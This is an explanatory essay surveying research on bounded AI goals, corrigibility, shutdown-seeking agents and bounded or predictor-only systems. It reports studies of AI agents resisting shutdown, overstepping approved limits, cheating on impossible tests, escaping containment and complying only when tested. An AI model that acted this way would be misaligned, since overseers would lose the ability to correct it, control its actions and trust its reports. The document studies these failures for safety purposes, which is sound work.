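*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) suggests ways to train language models to accept correction and shutdown. Developers could write a formal measure of corrigibility, reward agents that score well on it when interacting with simulated operators, and fine-tune a model on the successful runs. People could also rate how much a model empowers and defers to them, while testers try to provoke it into resisting correction.

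Unlike utility indifference, this goal gives an agent a direct reason to pass it on to its successors, since an uncorrectable successor would defeat the agent's only purpose. The safeguard also doesn't depend on whether the operators' order is bounded, because the order is never the agent's own final goal. However, corrigibility can itself become an unlimited goal. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might spend enormous resources repeatedly verifying that it could still shut down. A formal measure of corrigibility is also a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it.

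Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead ranks several objectives. Deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible and telling the truth come above keeping impact low, and doing the task comes last. Nayebi proves that this ranking makes an agent exactly corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game where it sees only part of the situation. A second theorem covers agents that create other agents over many rounds. Its guarantee is weaker because the agent learns each objective from data and plans imperfectly. If the learning and planning errors are small, the theorem limits the probability of breaking a safety requirement, including the requirement that successors obey shutdown commands.

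The main remaining difficulty is learning the objectives that accurately, which becomes harder in situations unlike the agent's training data. Deference, like low impact, also keeps its place in the ranking only if the task reward is bounded.

### An agent that seeks its own shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. The agent would do its job because its operators had agreed to switch it off afterwards. They argue that developers could implement this with reinforcement learning, and that it avoids some of the dangers of instrumental convergence, since survival would not serve the agent's goal. The goal could also act as a trip wire, because an agent that became able to break out of its controls would use that ability to switch itself off. The shutdown would warn developers, and the agent would no longer be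 running.

The goal of being shut down is bounded by design, because an agent that is off has nothing more to gain. But an agent that wants to stay off forever has reason to prevent anyone from restarting it, perhaps by disabling the people who could. A goal that counts only the moment of shutdown removes that incentive.

Soares and colleagues raised the best-known objection, that the agent may deliberately do harm so that people will switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this. The design works best with short, achievable tasks. If making 1,000 paperclips is easier than frightening the operators, the agent makes the paperclips, but a job that takes years would make threats more attractive.

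The main weakness of making an agent want to be switched off is that this gives it no reason to care what successors it leaves running. It could build an ordinary maximiser to help it get switched off sooner, and that maximiser would keep running afterwards.

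## Do today's AI agents behave like unbounded optimisers?

Designers who write a utility function can decide whether it has a limit, but nobody writes one for the AI agents that companies use today. Most of these agents are language models that work with tools, sometimes for hours at a time. Developers first train the model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples and human judgements, and usually add reinforcement learning on tasks.

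These stages could push an agent's behaviour in different directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that a language model is not an optimiser before reinforcement learning and has to be trained to act like one. Many people therefore assume that language models are less likely than pure reward-maximisers to pursue a goal without limit. But reinforcement learning favours whatever scores higher, and it has already produced models whose legal answers included more citations but became less accurate. Researchers have to watch agents work to find out which tendency prevails, preferably on tasks long enough for an agent to reach its target and go past it.

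### Keeping two quantities in a healthy range

Roland Pihlakas, who proposed giving AI systems goals with a healthy range, has also tested whether language models can pursue such goals. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played four text games, with ten runs of 100 steps per game. At every step, the model received the rules, the current state and the full history of its actions and rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

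In one game, the model had to keep each of two quantities near a target of 100. Both drifted at random, and the model could add to either but not subtract. Each unit it added earned a point. If a quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points per unit of distance at every step. If a quantity was 30 units too high, the model therefore lost 300 points in a step and could only wait for the quantity to drift back down. The game reported these gains and losses to the model separately, without a total.

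Both models largely succeeded when they had one quantity to manage. When they had two, they often did well for a while and then drove one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept adding to a quantity that was already too high. It finished that run 227 units above the target, and another run almost 11,000 units above.

A maximiser would have played differently, even though this looks like the work of an unbounded optimiser. Near the end of the more extreme run, GPT-4o mini earned 325 points by adding 325 units and lost about 110,000 points for the excess. Even an agent that cared only about the points for adding units could have done better by adding a million at once, since the rules set no upper limit. The model instead added 15, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and kept raising the amount by five, with a few pauses, until the end.

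That looks more like continuing a number sequence. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call this self-imitation drift and list it as one of four possible causes. The model might instead fall back on maximising when it is uncertain. Its training might have added separate rewards together, so that a gain on one could make up for a loss on another. A long, repetitive task might also gradually shift the model's internal state.

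In another game, the model had to divide ten units per step between two stocks, with each extra unit in a stock earning less than the last. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with an even split but was putting all ten units into one stock by step 11, and it kept that split until the end. In the last step, it earned less than one point from those units and lost 460 points for the imbalance. An explicit hint about balance improved the results but did not prevent every failure.

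When the task was to harvest a renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed regrowth, while GPT-4o mini took too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units while the stock was full, although it could have taken 5 at every step without running the stock down. A drive to maximise would not produce this mistake, but the model could make it by imitating its own earlier moves.

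*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same tests, adds that some runs succeeded to the end, and that a model that began to fail usually did not recover. The researchers published logs and annotated examples but no failure rates. Their tests therefore show that such runaways happen in small, older models, but not how often they happen or whether the strongest current models have the same weakness.

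Other studies have found models that cannot tell when a result is good enough. In *SimulCost* (2026), language models chose settings for physics simulations. Some found an adequate setting early but kept looking for the best one, although they had been told that every attempt added to the cost. Experts who read the logs also found the opposite fault, where a model accepted the first setting that worked and missed a more efficient one. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) compares two automated research systems and reports that the one with several criteria to meet fixated on a single metric.

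### Do models fail the same way each time?

An agent with a wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake whenever it repeats a task. Hägele and colleagues tested this by splitting a model's error into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose two agents repeatedly fill orders for exactly 1,000 paperclips. Agent A always delivers 1,100, so it has a bias of 100 and no variance. Agent B delivers 900 half the time and 1,100 the other half, so it has no bias and a variance of 10,000. Both have a mean squared error of 10,000, but only A always misses in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues call the share of this error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for A and 1 for B.

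The researchers measured what share of the errors was random in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. The random share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. This also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so question difficulty does not fully explain it. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample.

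In larger Qwen3 models, a smaller share of the error was random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser step by step. As the networks grew, they learned the correct target faster than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to a tenth, but an agent can't average its actions in the world, such as placing an order for wire.

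Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for goals that developers specify badly, which they believe were rare in their own tasks. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the consistent part of the error would come to dominate as models improve. Goodhart's law concerns those cases, so the study is weak evidence against the argument from over-optimisation.

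The measure can also count systematic behaviour as random. Suppose half the runs of the two-quantity game end on target and half end 200 units above it. The average is 100 units above, so bias² and variance are both 10,000 and the random share is 50%, even though every failed run went the same way. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the failures in their games were structured and not just incoherent. Both findings can be true, because the timing of a failure may be random while its form is predictable.

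Runs of the same long task vary widely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business. A run can exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear link to when the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, filled up.

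### Agents that no longer know their limits

Because the context window is finite, the software around an agent often replaces old history with a summary. The summary tends to record progress and next steps, and may leave out what the agent must not do. For the paperclip agent, it might record that the agent has made 600 paperclips, that wire is running low and that a supplier has stock, but omit the rule about asking before spending more than $10,000.

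*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, tested whether this makes agents overstep their limits on legitimate tasks with no attacker present. Its test environment, FORGE-BENCH, simulates 16 kinds of work, such as sorting a mailbox, refunding customers and repairing a live service. The study independently varied whether the task was urgent, whether the summary kept the agent's limits, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. The agent could always finish or stop without breaking a rule. A run counted as a loss of control only if a forbidden action took effect.

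Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, completed 1,200 runs across six kinds of work. Each row of the table covers 300 of those runs.

| Limits in the agent's context | Forbidden action possible | Runs with loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.33% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

Urgency mattered less. When the limits were missing and a forbidden action was possible, it raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%.

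Ying and colleagues then ran the most dangerous combination, with urgency, on the ten other kinds of work. Agents lost control in 62% of 250 runs, with rates ranging from 30% to 92% across models. When the researchers repeated all 250 runs with the limits left in the context, none ended in loss of control. In further tests on four kinds of work, shortening the history to a summary led to no loss of control when the summary kept the limits, but agents lost control in 87% of runs when it omitted them.

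These effects are large, but the experimenters deliberately removed the limits from the summaries, so the results do not show how often ordinary summaries lose them. Breaking a rule the agent does not know about also reveals little about its aims. In one task, the agent had to restore a failing service, but the summary omitted the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. The agent restored an earlier version without asking, as a new employee with the same notes might have done.

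The 9.33% is harder to excuse because the agents in those 28 runs could read the limits and broke them anyway. Those runs came from the six original kinds of work, so the absence of such violations in the later 250 runs does not offset them.

The contents of an agent's context can also lead it away from its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of a simulated hedge fund. Most of the latest models kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too.

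### Do agents accept shutdown?

An agent with an unlimited goal has reason to resist shutdown even when the request is clear. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time after the researchers clarified that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. When they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, the rate fell to 2%. Thorstad thinks most of the other twelve models' results may count against widespread resistance.

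*ShutdownMod* (2026) gives newer figures for seven models on programming tasks, where the agent could check a signature to confirm that a shutdown request was genuine. In sessions replayed from the SWE-chat data set, Qwen failed to comply 6.1% of the time, Kimi 1.8% and DeepSeek 1.7%, while the other four models always complied. The failure rate was 2.7% for direct requests to stop and 2.4% for requests that cited a production incident, but only 0.3% when someone cancelled the task. On two standard programming benchmarks, four of the models failed to comply at most 1.1% of the time. A monitor that looked only for open refusals or requests for delay would miss most of the failures on those benchmarks.

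### Persistence can be enough

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, draws on reports in which leading laboratories disclosed, between May and September 2026, that their agents had exceeded their approved limits and in some cases reached the systems of real organisations. His model suggests how this can happen to an agent with an ordinary, limited task. On each attempt, the agent may complete the task (with probability s), stop safely (g) or overstep its limits (e). Otherwise it tries again. If these probabilities stay constant and nothing ends the attempts,

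chance of eventually overstepping = e / (s + g + e)

Suppose that on each attempt the paperclip agent has a 20% chance of filling the order, a 4% chance of stopping safely and a 1% chance of overstepping. Its chance of eventually overstepping is then 4%. If the order is impossible to fill, that chance rises to 20%. If the agent also never stops safely, it is certain to overstep eventually, even though its goal is only 1,000 paperclips.

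The probability e is the chance that the agent tries something forbidden multiplied by the chance that its surroundings let the action succeed, so halving either one halves e. Bouke audited 22 incidents dating from January 2025 onwards, and in 20 of them the surroundings let an out-of-scope action take effect. He also calculates from developers' figures that agents coordinated outside their permitted scope about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. Agents may spend longer on tasks they can't solve, which would account for part of the difference.

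### Four explanations and how to separate them

An agent may go too far because it has an unlimited goal, lacks information about its limits, learned in training to exploit whatever is scored, or is erratic. These explanations lead to different predictions about how it will behave.

| Explanation | Prediction | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited goal | The agent keeps going after it has filled the order, and breaks limits it can read | Leave the agent running with spare resources and its limits in view |
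| Missing limit | Failures stop when the limit returns to the context | Repeat the same task with and without the limit |
| Reward hacking learned in training | The agent pursues the visible score, and does so more after more reinforcement learning | Compare versions of one model from before and after that training, with the score shown and hidden |
| Incoherence | Failures differ from one repeat to the next | Save the state just before a failure and restart from it many times |

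An unlimited goal fits the present evidence least well. Grok 4's resistance almost disappeared when the shutdown order was worded more clearly, but clearer wording would give a true maximiser no reason to comply. However, a capable agent with such a goal might comply in a test so that developers would keep using it. These experiments can't exclude that possibility, which becomes more serious as agents get better at recognising tests.

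Ying and colleagues have already tested whether missing limits explain the behaviour, and their results supported that explanation. But missing limits cannot explain the runaways in the two-quantity game, where the model received the rules at every step. Evidently, an agent can have information in its context and still not act on it.

The best evidence for learned reward hacking comes from programming. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Giving agents the option to abort the task cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9%. An agent intent on the highest score would have kept cheating, so the lack of an acceptable way to stop seems to explain much of the behaviour. The runaways in the two-quantity game were not reward hacking in the usual sense, because they lost the model far more points than they gained.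 They might still reflect a habit, learned in training, of increasing any visible reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest testing this by hiding the rewards and showing the model only the two quantities.

Self-imitation does not fit any row of the table because it produces regular behaviour without a goal. To isolate it, researchers could save GPT-4o mini's run at about step 50, when one quantity had begun to climb, and restart it 30 times with the history intact. If the same quantity rose in almost every restart, the failure would not be random. They could then restart it another 30 times with the rules and current levels but no record of earlier moves. If the model let the quantity fall back, the record of its own moves was driving the runaway. If the model kept adding to it, the cause would have to lie in what the model had learned in training.

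## Are bounded systems useful enough, and would they stay bounded?

An AI system that cannot do much damage is safer whatever makes it fail, whether an unlimited goal, a missing instruction or inconsistency. This is the argument for limiting what a system can do instead of trying to perfect its aims. But bounded systems can replace general AI only if they do most of the work people want from it and their owners leave the limits in place.

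### A drug researcher with no talent for persuasion

Convergence Analysis designed Bounded AI for a future in which nobody slows AI development and nobody learns in time how to align arbitrarily strong systems. Developers would make each system strong in the skills its job requires and weak in those that would help it escape or take over. Mateusz specifies such a system by how large its effects can be inside and outside its domain, and whether people can interrupt them in each case. The system counts as bounded if these answers show that using it will not cause unacceptable damage. The limits should be stricter outside the domain, where operators have less control.

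One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It reads the literature, chooses which kinds of molecule to search, and then designs and runs tests in glassware or on organoids (small pieces of lab-grown tissue that mimic organs). The table matches his safeguards to the four questions.

| | Limits on the effects | Ways to interrupt them |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | The search favours molecules similar to drugs that people have already tested | A person or a non-AI program checks every experiment before it runs |
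| Outside the laboratory | The assistant is poor at persuasion and cannot copy itself to other computers | Long trials on animals and people come before any general use |

An assistant for drug research needs to understand chemistry and experimental design and be able to browse the web. Mateusz would not give it a good understanding of human psychology or the computer engineering skills it would need to escape. He points out that its training need not include politics or social life.

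These limits work less well against dangers that come from the chemistry itself. The assistant has to predict which molecules are poisonous in order to reject them, and anyone who reverses its ranking gets a list of poisons. Mateusz calls a domain "high-risk" when the skills that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that cause great damage. His examples include medical research, self-driving cars and psychotherapy. In the drug example, safety therefore depends heavily on who or what checks the experiments, and on who owns the assistant.

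He also excludes domains that people understand too poorly to set limits for, such as AI safety research as a whole. A bounded system could still do parts of that research if people could check the results.

The proposal depends on what Mateusz calls the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities" conjecture, which holds that some systems are capable enough to deliver the main benefits of superintelligence but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. He leaves open whether this zone exists, how large it is and whether a system would stay in it. The answers probably vary by domain. AlphaFold seems to be in the zone for predicting protein shapes. Psychotherapy may have no such zone, because a good therapist has to be able to change people's minds.

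### Gaps that nobody designed

Mateusz cited the language models of early 2025 as evidence that general knowledge does not bring mastery of every field. They contained a great deal of knowledge but had changed the economy little, and companies had to do a lot of work to adapt one to a new job. OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play perfect tic-tac-toe, even after someone explained how. Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web searches, failed to add four-digit numbers. And o1 did worse than the older GPT-4o on some language tasks, which suggested that improving one skill may weaken another.

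By late 2026 this was weak evidence that models would stay within safe limits. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Mateusz's list of forbidden skills for a software-writing agent includes escaping from its computer and planting vulnerabilities. Agents that are good at programming and computer use have turned out to be able to do much the same things.

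Researchers also use general-purpose models in laboratory science. Google built its AI Co-Scientist on Gemini, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists successful validation in three biomedical areas. The British funding agency ARIA, in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), describes AI systems connected to automated laboratories. These systems propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again. ARIA sees only "early shoots" so far, but the systems' work is already close to that of Mateusz's assistant.

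Models may still be much better at some things than others, but a gap between abilities that nobody designed may not appear in the next model. Mateusz foresaw this and argued that developers might then be able to shape a model's skills deliberately. AlphaFold supports that part of his argument, since its developers limited it to one kind of problem from the start.

### General ability from many small jobs

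Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) looks at the services AI systems provide, rather than picturing superintelligence as a single mind with a utility function. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One service might translate contracts and another diagnose skin diseases. No single agent needs to be general, because the services are general as a collection, which can include services that develop new ones. According to a summary by Rohin Shah (2019), also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, automated AI research could take this collection beyond human ability before anyone built a single superintelligent agent.

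AI has developed only partly towards specialised systems. These are common in science, but the biggest commercial developers sell models that work in almost every field. Stanford HAI finds that most AI models for science come from universities and governments, while industry dominates general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model can still act as a bounded service if each job has a budget and an end, but those limits come from how people use the model, and another user can remove them.

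Bounded services can also form an unbounded system. Suppose the paperclip company uses one service to forecast demand, another to buy wire, a third to run the machines and a fourth to sell the output. Each has a limited goal and finishes within an hour. A short program calls them in turn, spends the profit on more machines and repeats, with no stopping point. If every round adds 1% to the number of machines, 1,000 rounds multiply it by about 21,000.

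Mateusz accepts that the combined system's capabilities are what matter. Agent software can expand what a model does, and monitoring can restrict it. The paperclip company would therefore need to limit the number of rounds and the total spending as well as the length of each job. But only whoever assembles the system can easily set these limits. A company that sells the forecasting service may never learn that its service is being run in a loop.

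Even a system that only gives advice can lead people to build an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a person who asks an AI for the best plan that their resources allow. The AI is one of those resources, and may be the most powerful, so the best plan could be to let it act on its own. The person could rule out such plans, but would then get a weaker one. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* adds that anyone who can build an aligned general AI, from tools or otherwise, could probably build a misaligned agent by the same methods. It quotes Drexler as saying of worries about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated". His model shows how people could get general ability without a general agent, but it does not prevent anyone from building one.

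### An AI that only predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. It could help researchers develop theories and plan experiments, check the actions of other AI systems, and assist people trying to build stronger AI safely. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain the idea by dividing agency into the actions open to a system, how strongly it pursues goals, and its intelligence. Scientist AI would limit the first two but let its intelligence grow, and unlike Mateusz's drug assistant, it could know about everything.

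*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a predictor. Developers would first relabel ordinary text as a record of who claimed what. The predictor would then learn to estimate whether each claim was true, rather than imitate the people who made it. Training would reward it for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what happened after someone used its answers. For example, if the paperclip company wanted a demand forecast, the developers could not select the version of the predictor whose forecasts had led to the most sales.

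They then derive a limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

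These figures are invented. Bengio and colleagues support their claim that R and C are small mainly by argument. They reason that a serious catastrophe would require the predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. If a harmful plan required the predictor to miss 20 warnings, and it missed each one independently 1% of the time, the chance of missing them all would be 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. But if one misconception caused all 20 errors, that chance could be as high as 1%. The guarantee depends on how often errors share a cause, which may be hard to determine for a large neural network.

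The guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. Bengio and colleagues state what the relabelling of text must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) studies another problem, that predictions can change the events they describe. Suppose manufacturers ask how likely a wire shortage is. If the predictor announces 99%, they all hoard wire and the shortage happens 99% of the time. If it announces 40%, only a few hoard and it happens 40% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate once announced, but the average squared error is about 0.01 for the first and 0.24 for the second. A predictor trained on the results of its own forecasts could therefore learn to cause shortages. Bengio and colleagues rule out such training and propose using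 separate, inspectable code to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. The lattice paper proposes that the predictor report a set of answers instead of picking one.

People could still turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the action, report the result and ask again. They want technical guardrails, security and laws to prevent this. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

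The predictor's first planned use is as a guardrail for other companies' agents. The guardrail would compare the odds of harm if an agent acts with the odds if it doesn't. Suppose the paperclip agent tries to buy from a new supplier, and the predictor estimates that this would raise the chance of river pollution from 0.1% to 1%. The odds rise about tenfold, so a guardrail that allowed at most a fivefold increase would block the purchase.

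LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, has received C$300 million in backing from Canada and Germany, which will pay for more researchers and computing power (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. Until then, nobody can say how useful a predictor would be compared with an agent.

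### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre offers a simpler rule. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that nobody should build them without a guarantee that they are secure. He expects AI tools without this combination to provide almost everything people want, and thinks they are probably manageable. His later essay *Control Inversion* extends the argument, claiming that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of giving it to the people who build them.

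AlphaFold is highly capable in one field but neither general nor autonomous. The drug assistant would have some autonomy within a narrow field, and Scientist AI would be intelligent and general but would not act on its own. A loop of services could be intelligent, general and autonomous even if no single service in it was all three.

Aguirre's rule is hard to apply because each property comes in degrees. An agent that asks for approval every hour is less autonomous than one that asks every week, and no obvious line separates them. Autonomy is also the easiest property to add later. Making a system general or intelligent takes expensive training, whereas a user can make a predictor autonomous by putting it in a loop with a few lines of code.

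### Why owners would remove the limits

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that systems which only advise people will lose to systems that act, partly because acting without approval is faster. Suppose the paperclip agent takes ten hours to fill an order, including one hour waiting for a person's approval. Removing that step saves 10% of the time. If a better model does the other nine hours of work in about five minutes, the order takes about 65 minutes with approval and five without it, so the company can work about 13 times as fast by dropping the check. The incentive to remove human approval therefore grows as AI improves. People may also become worse at checking as they lose practice and come to trust the machine.

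Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and when to stop. It can also choose not to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, given enough data to learn when action helps. This argument leaves out risk and doesn't show that the agent's advantage is large. Language models acquired much of their broad knowledge by predicting fixed text, and Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can identify the most informative experiment for people to run, which would recover some of an agent's advantage, though at human speed.

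Mateusz argues instead that bounded systems need not give up the advantages of agents, because they may act as long as they stay inside their domain. His drug assistant shows the limits of this reply, since a person or a program has to approve every experiment. The delay returns if a person does it. The system can be fast if a program does it, but only in work where a program can recognise danger.

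A commenter on Mateusz's post doubts that any of this would stop other developers from building something more powerful. Mateusz answers that people judge the risks and benefits of stronger AI partly by what is already available, so useful bounded systems might change that judgement. Bengio and colleagues similarly hope that safe ways to get the benefits would make it easier to agree on international rules.

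A small example illustrates the argument that rules are necessary. Two companies each earn 10 if both keep their systems limited. If only one removes the limits, it earns 15 and the other earns 3. If both remove them, each earns 6. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by removing the limits, so both end up with 6 instead of 10. A fine of 6 for removing them would reverse the incentive. Lawsuits or lost customers after an accident could have the same effect, but only if the company expected to bear the cost.

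### What developers say and what they build

The leading developers have not been aiming for bounded systems. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these companies were increasingly focused on agents that could plan, act and pursue goals across almost every task people do. Mateusz says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not interested in systems whose safety comes from being bounded. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that users want agents, which gives companies a commercial reason to build them. Bengio and colleagues cite Stuart Russell's estimate of the possible rewards, which puts the present value of human-level AI at about $10 quadrillion.

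In 2026 some of the same companies began asking for restraint. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to develop capabilities more slowly until safety research could catch up. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on November 30 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter rules. Both cited their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet safety standards.

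These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the competition argument, because the companies gave up time and possibly revenue though no law forced them to. But a pause only delays building or releasing a system, and doesn't restrict what kind of system it is. The company can go back to building general agents once it decides for itself that its safeguards are good enough, and pressure from investors may be growing. CBS News notes in its interview with Bengio, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that Anthropic recently became the first AI lab to sell shares to the public.

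An agreement between companies would reduce each one's fear of falling behind, but it could break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises developers on how to avoid this when they cooperate on safety. Legislation would avoid some of that risk and could also bind companies that refused to join an agreement. Companies would have the same fear of falling behind under the "principled limit" on optimisation that Maier and colleagues want, since a company that trained for longer than its rivals might gain an advantage.

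Mateusz suggests that governments could require a specification for each high-risk use of AI. It would set out the system's domain, the limits on its capabilities and the measures that keep it within those bounds. An inspector could check these for a drug assistant in one laboratory. If a customer later connected the assistant to other services, the combination would be a different system, so the rules would have to require a new specification for it.
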